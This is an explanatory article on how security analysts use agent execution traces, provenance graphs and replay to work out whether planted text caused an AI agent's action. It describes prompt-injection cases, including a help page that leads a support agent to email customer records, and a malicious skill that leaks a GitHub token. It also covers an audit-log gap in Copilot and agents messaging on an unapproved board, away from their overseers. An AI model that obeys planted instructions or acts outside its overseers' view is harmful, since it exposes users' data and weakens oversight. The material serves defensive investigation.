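# Agent execution traces in security analysis: linking requests, retrieved context, tool calls and downstream effects

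## What an agent run is and what a trace of it contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The actions go through tools, which are functions that search a document store, query a database, run a shell command or send an email. A run is one execution of the program, from a request to its last action. An agent execution trace is the linked record of one run. It contains the model's inputs and outputs, the tool calls and their results, the policy decisions that allowed or blocked those calls, and the downstream effects, which are changes outside the model, such as an altered file or a sent email.

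Developers mostly collect traces to find bugs and slow steps. Security analysts want them to learn why an agent acted, because agents read text that strangers wrote, and that text can change what an agent does. If a company's agent emails customer details to an unfamiliar address, an analyst can't tell from the email alone whether the instruction came from an employee or from a web page. The analyst also needs to know what happened before the email and how those events connect to it.

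### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, usually called the harness, first assembles a prompt. Besides the user's message, which may be only a sentence, the prompt contains tool definitions, the developer's instructions, a description of file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory. Each message has a role that indicates its priority (from highest to lowest, system, developer, user or assistant).

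The model's output is either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example a shell command that prints a file. The model can't run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call. Each call shares an identifier with its output, so a reader of the record can match them.

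Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small worked session. A user asks for the failing tests in a file to be fixed. The model has the harness run the tests (three fail), reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests and reports success. The report is a single sentence, while the effect that matters is a changed file. (The two companies use "turn" differently: for Bolin a turn is the whole journey from user message to reply, for Anthropic it is one round of model output and tool results. "Run" and "step" avoid the clash.)

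A few details of the loop affect what an analyst can recover later. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that the user can't read. A page that the agent read in the first minute may then not appear in readable form in the prompt that led to an action in the second hour, so the record has to keep each input as the model received it. The record should also include blocked calls, because in Anthropic's system the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries something else. The harness receives only what a tool returns, so if the tool belongs to another system, that system's own logs probably contain the fullest account of the effect.

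Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, put the loop in a compact form. A run is a sequence of steps

Π = s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩.

The context Γᵢ at step i contains all the inputs, outputs and reasoning text the model has accumulated so far. Each result becomes part of the context for later steps, and anything in the context can affect the next call, whether it came from the user's request or a stranger's web page.

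### Planted text, sources and sinks

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. The model has no such boundary, and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Prompt injection exploits this. It is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and instead writes something the system will later process. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

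Attackers also try this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or normal usually miss fully developed prompt injection attacks, which read like ordinary office correspondence. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up about restructuring and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

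OpenAI therefore borrows two terms from older security engineering. A source is a point where untrusted content can enter, and a sink is an action with security consequences. An attacker needs both. Cai and colleagues apply the terms to tools. They define a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content (a web search, an inbox reader, a memory lookup) and a sink as any tool whose invocation may cause a security-relevant effect (sending email, executing code, posting to a web address). Finding both in one run proves little, because an agent that researches a topic online and writes up a report passes from source to sink every time it does its job. The analyst looks for an influence path, a chain of links by which content from the source affected what happened at the sink.

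### Six records from a support desk

In this invented example, a software company runs a support agent that answers customer tickets. The agent can search the company's help site, query the customer database and send email. Outside contributors can edit the help site. On Monday one of them adds a paragraph to the page on invoice exports, worded as a routine procedure: before resolving an export error, send the affected customers' contact details to a billing verification address. On Tuesday an employee, M. Okafor, asks the agent to answer a ticket about a failed export.

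| Record | Time | Identity | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mon 16:40:12 | guest-3051, outside contributor | Edits a help page | page H-112, version 7 |
| R2 | Tue 09:14:02 | m.okafor, employee | Asks the agent to answer a ticket | ticket T-4821; run 58c1, span a1 |
| R3 | Tue 09:14:06 | support-agent | Retrieves the help page | page H-112, version 7; run 58c1, span a2, parent a1 |
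| R4 | Tue 09:14:11 | svc-support, the agent's service account | Queries the customer database; twelve records come back | run 58c1, span a3, parent a1 |
| R5 | Tue 09:14:19 | svc-support | Calls the email tool with the twelve records in the body, addressed to verify@ledgerdesk.example | message M-9037; run 58c1, span a4, parent a1 |
| R6 | Tue 09:14:20 | mail gateway | Delivers the message to ledgerdesk.example | message M-9037 |

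Each of these looks routine on its own. Contributors edit help pages every day, and R1 is a short edit on the topic of the page. R2 is part of Okafor's job. The agent is supposed to consult the help site, so R3 looks normal. The agent looks up customers for nearly every ticket, its service account has permission to do so, and twelve records is well below the threshold for a bulk-export alert. Customers have outside addresses, so R5 resembles hundreds of other messages that week. In R6, the gateway is handling a message from a trusted internal account.

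An innocent sequence of events could leave almost the same records. Okafor might have told the agent to send the details to a billing contractor. Or the customer might have named the address in the ticket, which is also text from outside the company that reached the model. In both cases, R4, R5 and R6 could be identical to the ones here.

The invented example resembles a set of real weaknesses, nicknamed "SalesBleed", that Poireault (2026) described in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Prompt injection could exploit them to expose customer data held by Salesforce's agents. The data could leave through DNS, the system that looks up internet names, rather than through email.

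### Transcript, log, trace, provenance graph

How much an analyst can make of the support-desk run depends on the form in which the company kept it.

A chat transcript holds the messages between user and agent, which here are Okafor's request and a reply that the ticket has been answered. It may omit the retrieval, the query and the email.

An event log is a list of timestamped events. The logs of the help site, the agent platform, the database and the mail gateway together hold all six records, and an analyst can sort them by time. But every run of the agent uses the svc-support account, so if a dozen tickets are open at 09:14, the time and the account name don't show which run made the query in R4.

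Traces come from work on distributed systems that was unrelated to security. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google followed individual requests through its services. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw only that the search was slow might not know which service was at fault. Dapper gave each request a trace ID and recorded each operation within it as a span, with its own ID, the ID of its parent operation, and start and end times. Programs passed these IDs along when they called one another, so the whole tree of operations could be rebuilt afterwards.

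OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of instrumentation, keeps the same design. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as, roughly, a collection of structured logs with correlation and hierarchy added. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends it to agents with standard operation names such as `invoke_agent`, `chat`, `retrieval` and `execute_tool`; in April 2026 these still had the status "Development". In the table, a1 is the span for the whole run, and the retrieval, the query and the email call are its children. (A full trace would also have a span for each call to the model.)

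Some of Dapper's design choices suit security work badly. It stored the names of the calls between services but not their contents, which might include data that engineers shouldn't see. Sigelman and colleagues also found that tracing one request in thousands was enough for many uses. But a security analyst needs the trace of the particular run that went wrong, and needs its contents to find a planted instruction. The agent conventions make recording message content opt-in, so unless the company had turned it on, the trace could show that the agent read a page and sent an email without including the text of either. David C instead recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, along with tool use.

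Trace IDs also stop at the boundary of the instrumented software. AWS's *AGENTSEC05-BP02 Implement distributed tracing for agent interactions* warns that when one service leaves a message in a queue for another, the receiver often starts a new trace. It recommends a separate correlation ID that the application creates and passes along. R1 and R6 have no run ID, so they can be linked to the run only through the page version and the message number, if those were recorded.

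Even with all of that in place, the tree has no edge from the help page to the email. R3 and R5 are both children of a1, so the tree shows that the same run did both things, in that order. A parent link records which operation started which, and was never meant to record whose text influenced what.

A separate tradition deals with that kind of relation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, finished its PROV family of specifications in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the parts. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a dataset. An activity is something that happens, using some entities and generating others. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for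 an activity, so the word is wider here than "AI agent". In the primer's running example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the record back from the chart to the aggregated figures, then to a government dataset and a list of regions, and finds the man who compiled the chart on behalf of his company.

The analyst wants to do something similar with R5, starting from the email and working backwards. PROV also treats each version of an edited page as a separate entity, so it keeps the harmless version 6 of H-112 distinct from the harmful version 7.

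*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to AI agents. Its provenance graph has two kinds of node. Artifacts have content that can be compared with other content, and occurrences have an actor and a time interval. A log line for a tool call mixes the two, so the graph splits it into the call and its output and joins them with a typed edge. The graph deliberately has no edges for order in time, so it does not record R5 as dependent on R3 just because R3 came thirteen seconds earlier.

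In such a graph, the text of the email links back to a model step, which links back to everything in its context: Okafor's request, the ticket, version 7 of the help page and the twelve customer records. The software can log all of those links, but not which inputs led the model to write that text, because the model received them all together. Someone has to infer this afterwards.

### Scoring the inference

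A tool that reads traces to infer influence paths can make two kinds of error, which are usually measured separately. Let TP be the number of real paths it flags, FP the number of false paths it flags, and FN the number of real paths it misses.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): of the paths flagged, the share that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): of the real paths, the share flagged.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): a single figure that is high only if both are.

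Cai and colleagues report precision of 0.921, recall of 0.935 and F1 of 0.928 on 400 test scenarios for NeuroTaint, their program for auditing runs after they finish.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and benchmarks tend to contain a far higher share of attacks than a support desk sees. Suppose a tool catches 94% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs that include 100 attacks, it would flag 94 attacks and 9,999 harmless runs, a precision of under 1%. On a test set that was half attacks, its precision would be about 99%.

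An analyst with R1 to R6, and perhaps a flag from such a tool, has evidence but not yet a finding. The analyst still has to work out what linking these records reveals about the email to ledgerdesk.example, and with how much certainty.

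## Which links between events can be logged and which must be inferred

Whether help page H-112 led to the support agent's email depends partly on what the software did, which it can log as it runs. It also depends on what the model would have done if given different text, which must be inferred.

A small addition to the formal model of a run shows why that matters. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, treat the agent's next action Aₜ as a random draw from the model's distribution over actions, given the context Hₜ that has built up before step t:

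Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

A harness can log all of Hₜ and the resulting Aₜ, but it can't log π, the policy that maps Hₜ to Aₜ. Whether the help page influenced the email depends on how likely π would have been to produce the email if the page had not been in the context. This must be inferred, because the log contains only one sample from π, drawn with the page present.

### Nine relations

Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance graph into nine relations, each with its own test. The software records logged links, which the survey calls "instrumented", during the run. A person or a model judges inferred links afterwards, and the agent reports declared links.

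| Relation | Meaning | Origin | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Logged | The model step behind R5 had the request, the ticket, page H-112 and the twelve records in its context |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Logged | The query in R4 produced the twelve records |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Logged if the store numbers its versions, otherwise inferred | Version 7 of H-112 replaced version 6 |
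| Derive | One text is a copy, summary or other reworking of another | Inferred or declared | The email body is a copy of the twelve records |
| Trigger | Without the source, the step would not have happened | Logged if software starts the step on an event, otherwise inferred | Okafor's request started the run (logged); the page may have caused the email (inferred) |
| Depend-on | Without the source, the step would have had different arguments | Inferred | Without the page, the query in R4 might have asked for one customer instead of twelve |
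| Support | Taken as true, the source justifies a claim or a step | Inferred or declared | The planted procedure, taken as true, justifies the email |
| Contradict | Two texts can't both hold at the same time | Inferred or declared | A rule against sending customer data outside the company conflicts with the planted procedure |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes a claim, stored note or step unusable | Inferred or declared | The billing team announces that no such procedure exists, which voids any note of it the agent saved |

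Software can always log "use" and "generate" links, and can sometimes log "update" and "trigger" links. It can never directly observe the other five types. The link the analyst cares about most, from the page to the email, is a trigger that depends on the model's choice, so the analyst must infer it.

Use and depend-on are easy to confuse, but a step may use ten documents and depend on only one. A complete log of use is still valuable for ruling out documents, because a document that never reached the model, directly or through an earlier step, didn't influence the run.

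The support relation is awkward for security work. A source supports a step if a third party who reads both texts, and assumes the source is true, judges that it justifies the step beyond a threshold fixed in advance. The planted paragraph passes this test because it reads as a company procedure that calls for the email. A graph could therefore correctly record that the page triggered and supported the email, even though the incident was data theft. None of the nine relations records that a person or a policy authorised an action, which seems like the largest gap in the set for investigating agents. Wang and colleagues considered such a relation but left it open because authorisation appears only indirectly in the works they reviewed.

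### Time order, stated reasons and finer logs

Timestamps can exclude a link between two events but can't establish one. R6 could not have influenced R3, because it came later. R3 came just before R5, but the request, the ticket and the database query also came before R5. In an agent loop, everything in the context precedes the next action, whether or not it influenced that action. This is why Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their graph's edges. A missing edge in their graph means only that nobody has established a dependence, so there may still be one.

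A link taken from the agent's own account of its actions is only declared, because that account is also model output. If the model wrote, just before the email call, that the billing procedure required it to send the details first, that statement doesn't establish that the procedure led to the call. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. He and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can also produce a plausible justification for a malicious call, so an attacker can exploit any system that relies on the explanation. The account is still useful for deciding what to test first. The survey's graph can hold the agent's claim and a reviewer's verdict on it as two separate edges, which keeps any disagreement visible.

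A token-by-token log would show more precisely what was in the context, which is another version of use. Trigger and depend-on concern a run in which the page was missing. That run never took place, so no log can record it, however detailed. Finding out what would have happened requires replay, which means restoring the context as it stood before R5, removing the page, and asking the model for its next action.

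Even with access to the model's internals, influence must still be inferred. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists the internals as a research direction for tracking influence. It proposes extending interventions into the model by changing something there and measuring the effect. Recording the activations alone would add data to the log without showing influence. Many companies also reach their models only through a provider's interface, which exposes no internals.

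### Content, control and delay

How planted text reaches a sink determines what evidence an analyst might find. Cai and colleagues define three kinds of flow.

In content propagation, the sink's arguments contain part of what the source returned, either copied or reworded. For example, the address in R5 is propagated content if the planted paragraph contained verify@ledgerdesk.example.

In control influence, the source's output changes whether the agent calls a sink, or which sink it calls, but none of that output appears in the call. Suppose the paragraph on the page had said that export errors are fixed by resetting the customer's account. The agent would call the reset tool with a customer number taken from the ticket. Nothing in the call would come from the page, so comparing the two would find no match.

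In delayed reuse, an agent stores source content that affects a later session or another agent. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day one, and a session on day four retrieves it for a report. The second session's trace starts with an ordinary memory lookup. Unless the memory store recorded where the saved note came from, nothing links the two traces. Better logging does help here, because the software carries out both the write to memory and the read from it.

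The three classes overlap, although Cai and colleagues call them orthogonal. Delayed reuse is content propagation or control influence with a storage step in the middle. Their main example of control influence is a poisoned search result that gets an agent to post its findings to an attacker's address. That address appears in the tool call, so by their definitions the case also involves content propagation.

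R5 is probably mixed in the same way, with the address as content and the decision to send anything as control. Matching the address to the page shows where the address came from, but not who decided to send the records. Okafor might have told the agent to send them to "the billing address on the help page", in which case the page supplied only the content and the control came from Okafor.

### Too many links, and too few

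An analyst who can't replay anything could assume, to be safe, that every output depends on everything in the context. Live defences based on information-flow control make roughly this assumption. They attach labels such as "untrusted" to data and block labelled data from certain uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design in which a model's response takes on the labels of every message and tool declaration the model received. The paper says this rule is "sound but may be overly conservative". Sound means that the rule misses nothing, provided the labels on the inputs are complete.

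Linking each tool call to every item in the context at that point can produce many false links. In a run with 40 context items and 10 tool calls, this rule yields 40 × 10 = 400 candidate links if all the items are present from the start. If the context instead grows by one item per call, from 31 at the first call to 40 at the last, the total is 31 + 32 + … + 40 = 355. If each call actually depended on one item, the 400 candidates would include all 10 true links (100% recall) and 390 false ones (2.5% precision).

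The labels also spread. After 09:14:06, everything the support agent writes carries the guest-3051 label, including a harmless reply to the customer. If that reply goes into the ticket history, the next agent to read the ticket gets the label too. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. Once nearly everything has the label, it is useless for telling cases apart.

Dividing the work among several agents with separate contexts can limit the spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that this reduces it, but that the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs, and twenty have 190. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, which is to identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those messages alone. The narrower label is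 then accurate by construction, because the other messages were not in the model's context. This works in a live system, but it can't relabel an email that has already been sent.

Matching exact strings, by contrast, misses some real links. A long, unusual string that appears in both a web page and an email is strong evidence of copying, but agents often summarise and paraphrase, and attackers can ask them to. In another of Cai and colleagues' cases, a research agent receives a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note but rewrite it "in polished analyst language". The resulting memo gives the diagnosis and treatment in new wording, so a search for the note's sentences finds nothing. Control influence may leave no matching string at all.

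Comparing texts by meaning catches more of the rewording, but it needs a similarity threshold. The customer's ticket and the help page would resemble each other even if nobody had copied anything, because both are about failed invoice exports.

### Replay as a test of influence

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, put the replay question as a formula. For an item X in context C and a proposed action Y,

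Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

This is called leave-one-out attribution, and it measures how much X raised the model's probability of producing Y. In an invented example, the model has an 80% chance of sending the email given the full context. Without the help page the chance falls to 1%, so the page scores ln(0.80 / 0.01) ≈ 4.4. Without Okafor's request it falls only to 60%, so the request scores about 0.3. Kim and colleagues report that the user's request contributes most to actions like this in ordinary runs, but that a piece of untrusted text contributes more in successful attacks.

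They compute these scores on a smaller stand-in model, partly because some providers' interfaces don't support the queries. The scores therefore describe the stand-in, and applying them to the agent that sent the email requires another inference. NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' auditing program, is even less direct because it gives a judge model a description of the altered context and has that model predict whether the agent would still have made the call.

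An analyst without access to probabilities can run the agent again and see what it does, but the agent's output varies by chance. An attack that works half the time, as OpenAI's example email did, will fail in about half of the replays even with the planted text left in. If the agent sends no email in a single replay without the page, that is therefore only weak evidence that the page caused the original email. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent sent the email in ten of twenty replays with the original context and in none of twenty without the page.

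He et al. hold the original history fixed up to the step in question and change only the outside text, because if the whole run is restarted, small differences in planning accumulate until the two runs are no longer comparable. They then compare the tool calls by meaning, since a one-word change in a subject line shouldn't count as a different action.

Holding the history fixed can hide the page's influence. By 09:14:19 the model may have written a note to itself that the customers' details must go to billing. If the analyst deletes the page but keeps the note, the agent may well send the email anyway, and the page will seem to have had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that removing an injection is often not enough for this reason, so they also blank out the reasoning the model wrote after reading it. An analyst who does the same should add a control replay, with the reasoning blanked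 and the page left in, to check whether the blanking alone changed the result.

Leave-one-out testing can also miss redundant sources. If the ticket and the help page both gave the address and the instruction, removing either one alone might change nothing, so neither would appear to be a cause. Removing items in pairs would catch this, but 40 items make 780 pairs.

Removing one item at a time from the run with 40 items and 10 calls takes 400 replays, one for each candidate link, before any are repeated. An investigation can usually test fewer links. R5 is a single call, and its main inputs were the request, the ticket, the page and the records. Replaying it twenty times for each removed input, and twenty times unchanged, takes 100 model calls. None of them has to send an email, because the analyst needs only the model's next proposed action.

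The best evidence here that reading texts can't replace replay comes from outside security. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a search agent on 1,000 questions that each require several facts. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point. One question asked for the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming the governor as Linda Lingle doesn't mention her party, but the agent needs her name to look it up.

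Over 23,322 such deletions, the median effect on the answer, the next query and the number of searches was zero. About 37% of the documents helped on balance. A document's effect was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with its usefulness to a reader who saw only that document. These results count against linking everything, because a typical item in the context makes no measurable difference. They also count against relying on text comparison, since an item's content is a poor guide to whether it made a difference.

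The result has some limitations. The measure of stand-alone usefulness barely varied, with only 3.3% of documents scoring above zero, although a second measure based on search rankings produced similar results. The test used a single small model as the agent and involved no attacker. Final answers also improved very slightly on average when a document was removed, so some of the 37% may reflect variation caused by the slightly different prompt rather than a need for the document.

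Even a perfect replay would not show whether whoever wrote the instructions had the authority to do so. He et al. set aside cases in which the user hands control to the untrusted text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". Anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the agent does it because the user asked it to complete the list. The support agent's case is similar, since the company wants it to follow procedures on the help site. Replay might show that the planted paragraph caused the email, but it would also show that a genuine procedure caused a genuine refund in a run without an attack. To distinguish the two, the analyst needs R1, which identifies who wrote version 7, and some record of whether that person was entitled to set procedure.

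### Replay and annotation before token-level logs

Wang and colleagues conclude that a company that wants to reconstruct its agents' actions should keep logging at the step level and spend its money on replay capability and a protocol for human annotation. They advise against paying for token-level logs, which yield no new relations.

The argument holds for causal links, and it follows from the definitions alone. It is less complete as a guide to budgeting, because replay needs the exact text the model received at each step, and the agent tracing conventions described earlier leave out message content unless a developer turns it on. A company with such traces has to pay for fuller logging before it can replay anything.

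Some finer records also make replay more precise. Suppose H-112 has twenty paragraphs and the guest wrote one. Deleting the whole page also removes nineteen legitimate paragraphs, so if the email then disappears, the analyst can't tell which paragraph was responsible. A record of who wrote each passage lets the analyst delete only the guest's paragraph. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats how finely to label a model's context as an open problem, and suggests practical units such as the message or the website the text came from, which are much coarser than individual tokens.

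Annotation is harder to justify in security than in fact-checking. Annotators are needed to label links as "support", "contradict" or "invalidate", but the planted procedure meets the test for "support". Replay and a record of authorisations would probably help an investigator more.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue for their rule with a design scenario and do not compare costs. Their wider claims about the field rest on a curated sample of 71 works, 17 of them unrefereed preprints, which they built by starting from 15 works and following citations in both directions. They screened and coded the works together, without an independent second coder, and report no measure of agreement. The preprints are concentrated in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and observability, the areas closest to this subject.

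These limits matter more for the survey's statements about what existing systems lack than for its definitions. The definitions, however, are hard to test. They are meant to lead two annotators to the same graph, but no benchmark in the survey's catalogue supplies correct answers for more than one of the nine relations.

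## What a trace should record, and what is lost when it does not

An analyst needs the model's exact input to replay a run, and the identities behind the request and the help page to judge authority. The analyst can't create these records afterwards, so an investigation depends heavily on what the company set its software to log, perhaps months earlier.

Several groups have published lists of what to log. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions name the operations in a trace and list the attributes each span should carry. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's provenance model with types for AI agents, tools, prompts and model calls. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps an agent's functions and logs every call to them. AWS publishes guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud.

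Evidence about what traces lose in working systems is thinner, and much of it comes from vendors. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes how the monitoring company Datadog watched its own agents with AI Guard, a product it sells. The post is decent evidence that certain gaps occur, but it gives few counts, so it can't reliably show how common they are.

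### The request and the requester

The analyst first needs to know what somebody asked the agent to do. The trace should record Okafor's exact words, because "answer ticket T-4821" and "send the details to the billing address on the help page" lead to opposite conclusions about the same email. If a timer, an incoming message or another agent started the run instead of a person, the trace should identify that trigger.

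None of the attributes that OpenTelemetry required or recommended for agent spans in April 2026 identifies the requester. The closest is a conversation ID, which links the messages in a session. A company that relies on it has to look up the session's owner elsewhere or add its own attribute. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests a log entry with seven fields, none of which identifies the requester: timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome.

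### The agent and the account it used

A receiving service logs the account that connected to it, so in R4 the database logged only the shared account, svc-support. Levine and colleagues want a trace to link the human or service that began the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account the receiving service authenticated. At the support desk, these are m.okafor, support-agent and svc-support.

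Borrowed personal credentials are arguably worse than a shared account, because the log then names a particular person who may have done nothing. Levine and colleagues describe a service whose log shows an engineer's token being used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent in the engineer's session made the request. They present this as a general hazard and don't say how often it happened at Datadog.

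Datadog's security researchers found that configuration files in a code project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer sent a prompt or approved a command. If that code could use credentials on the developer's machine, its actions would appear under the developer's name. AWS's *Appendix A*, a list of recommended practices, rates failing to separate agent and human permissions as high risk.

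Permissions also change over time. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by an engineer at Capital One, asks for evidence of the permissions in force when the action took place. Without that evidence, if the support company tightened svc-support's access on Wednesday, an analyst who looked up the account on Thursday would mistake the reduced permissions for those in force on Tuesday.

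All this assumes that the company knows the agent exists. Many companies route model traffic through a gateway, a proxy that applies rules and keeps logs. Datadog found that some of its own agents and other applications sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI, so an inventory or trace based only on gateway traffic would have missed them.

Even when an agent uses the gateway, much of its work never passes through it. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that this includes local planning, retrieval and tool work (this is a different Wang from the one cited for the provenance survey). The harness is therefore the better place to record runs, and the gateway's log can be used to check whether any agents are missing from those records.

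### The model and its instructions

To rerun a step, an analyst has to use the same model with the same instructions. OpenTelemetry has attributes for settings such as temperature, and separate ones for the model the application requested and the model that responded. These models may differ because a provider or gateway can serve a different model from the one requested. Levine and colleagues report that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models and that teams tend to keep older ones in production, so recording only "the support model" would be too vague.

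The agent's instructions are an opt-in attribute. A company that leaves it off could still recover them from the agent's version number if it changes the number with every edit and keeps each version's text. The PROV-AGENT design allows for such version information about models and tools, but Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their first implementation records only an ID and a name for the agent itself. It stores the model's name, provider and settings separately, with each prompt and response.

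The record should also include the software between the agent and the model. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many applications use to reach model providers. A company with only a complete list of its models couldn't have told which of its agents depended on those versions. Levine and colleagues therefore recommend an inventory that covers gateways and other dependencies, with version numbers.

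### Retrieved content

For each retrieved document, a trace should record the identifier and version, the time of retrieval, and the text as it entered the context, so that an analyst can tell what the model read and who could have written it. The text is needed because a harness may pass on only part of a page. OpenTelemetry's data source attribute on the agent span identifies a collection, such as the help site, so it doesn't distinguish page H-112 from its neighbours, or the harmless version 6 from version 7.

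Goli goes further and asks that the record show whether each input influenced a decision. Software can log only that an input reached the model, and unless the log is complete, a document missing from it may still have influenced the decision.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes returned information from a file without the expected entry in the audit log. His account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains how to reproduce the gap. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log recorded that Copilot had accessed the file for him, but it recorded nothing when he asked Copilot to leave out the link to the file.

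Korman doesn't give a cause, but the pattern suggests that the software created the entry from the link in the answer rather than from the read. If so, any trace that a company builds from an agent's output has the same weakness, because a user or an attacker can change that output.

An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used the trick to read files unnoticed. Korman found it by accident while testing his company's product, so he argues that ordinary use must have left gaps in many customers' logs. That is plausible, but he gives no figures. He also couldn't show a screenshot of an accidental case, because Copilot had shortened his chat history.

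By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracker still listed Korman's report as "reproducing". Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and rated the flaw "important". It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability, and told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from the independent publication Office 365 for IT Pros, also describes the gap and the fix. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

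For an analyst reviewing that period, a missing entry is weak evidence that Copilot did not read a file.

### Tool calls, and commands that run before them

For each tool call, a trace should record the definition (the description of the tool that the model received), the arguments the model supplied, and the result the tool returned. The definition is easy to overlook, but it is also text in the model's context, and a third party may have written it.

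Some tracing systems omit tool-call arguments on purpose. *Agent Tracing* documents a feature of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models. The feature stores the name and ID of each tool call but never the arguments. NVIDIA describes the output as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". For R5, it would record that the agent called an email tool, but not the address or the customer records. A separate audit output can hold the full content, and an analyst can join the two by request ID. NVIDIA also offers "replay", but this reproduces only the timing and size of requests to test a server's performance, so it can't show whether a help page influenced an email.

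AgentTrace keeps more, but its published algorithm stores summaries of the arguments and results. A summary of R5 might leave out verify@ledgerdesk.example, depending on the summarising function. Searching for copied text or doing a replay requires the original arguments and results.

Recording every tool call would still not have caught one attack that Datadog's researchers analysed. They had found a malicious skill in circulation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent can load when needed, and this one contained commands for the harness to run while it prepared the skill's text for the model. In a controlled test, the harness ran `gh auth token`, which prints the user's GitHub credential, and sent the result to the attacker's destination. The model received the skill only after this had happened, and it refused to follow it.

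A log of the model's inputs and outputs would show a suspicious skill and a correct refusal, so an analyst might well close the case as a successful defence even though the credential had already leaked. To catch this, the harness has to log the commands it runs independently of the model, including those before the first model call. Operating system records can also show these commands.

### Memory and delegation

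Records of memory reads and writes link one session to another. For each write, the trace should record the text, the run that wrote it and the sources the run had read. For each read, it should record the identifier of the stored note. AWS recommends a span for every memory read and write, and AgentCore, its hosting service for agents, produces these spans by default. None of the eight predefined operations in OpenTelemetry's April 2026 list were for memory, but according to Wang of TrueFoundry, the conventions included memory operations by August.

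The simplest way to preserve a note's origin is to store the run ID and source identifiers with the note, because a read span and a write span alone don't show where it came from.

When one agent hands work to another, the record should show which agent delegated, what text it passed on and what permissions went with the task. NVIDIA's format has an optional parent ID that lets an analyst see that a "researcher" worked for a "planner". AWS advises developers to put the trace ID and the correlation ID in every message between agents.

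A parent ID covers only the handoffs that the harness arranges. Goli cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. Messages like these reach an agent as retrieved content, so the trace should record who wrote each one, even if the sender and recipient had no formal connection.

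### Policy decisions, denials and approvals

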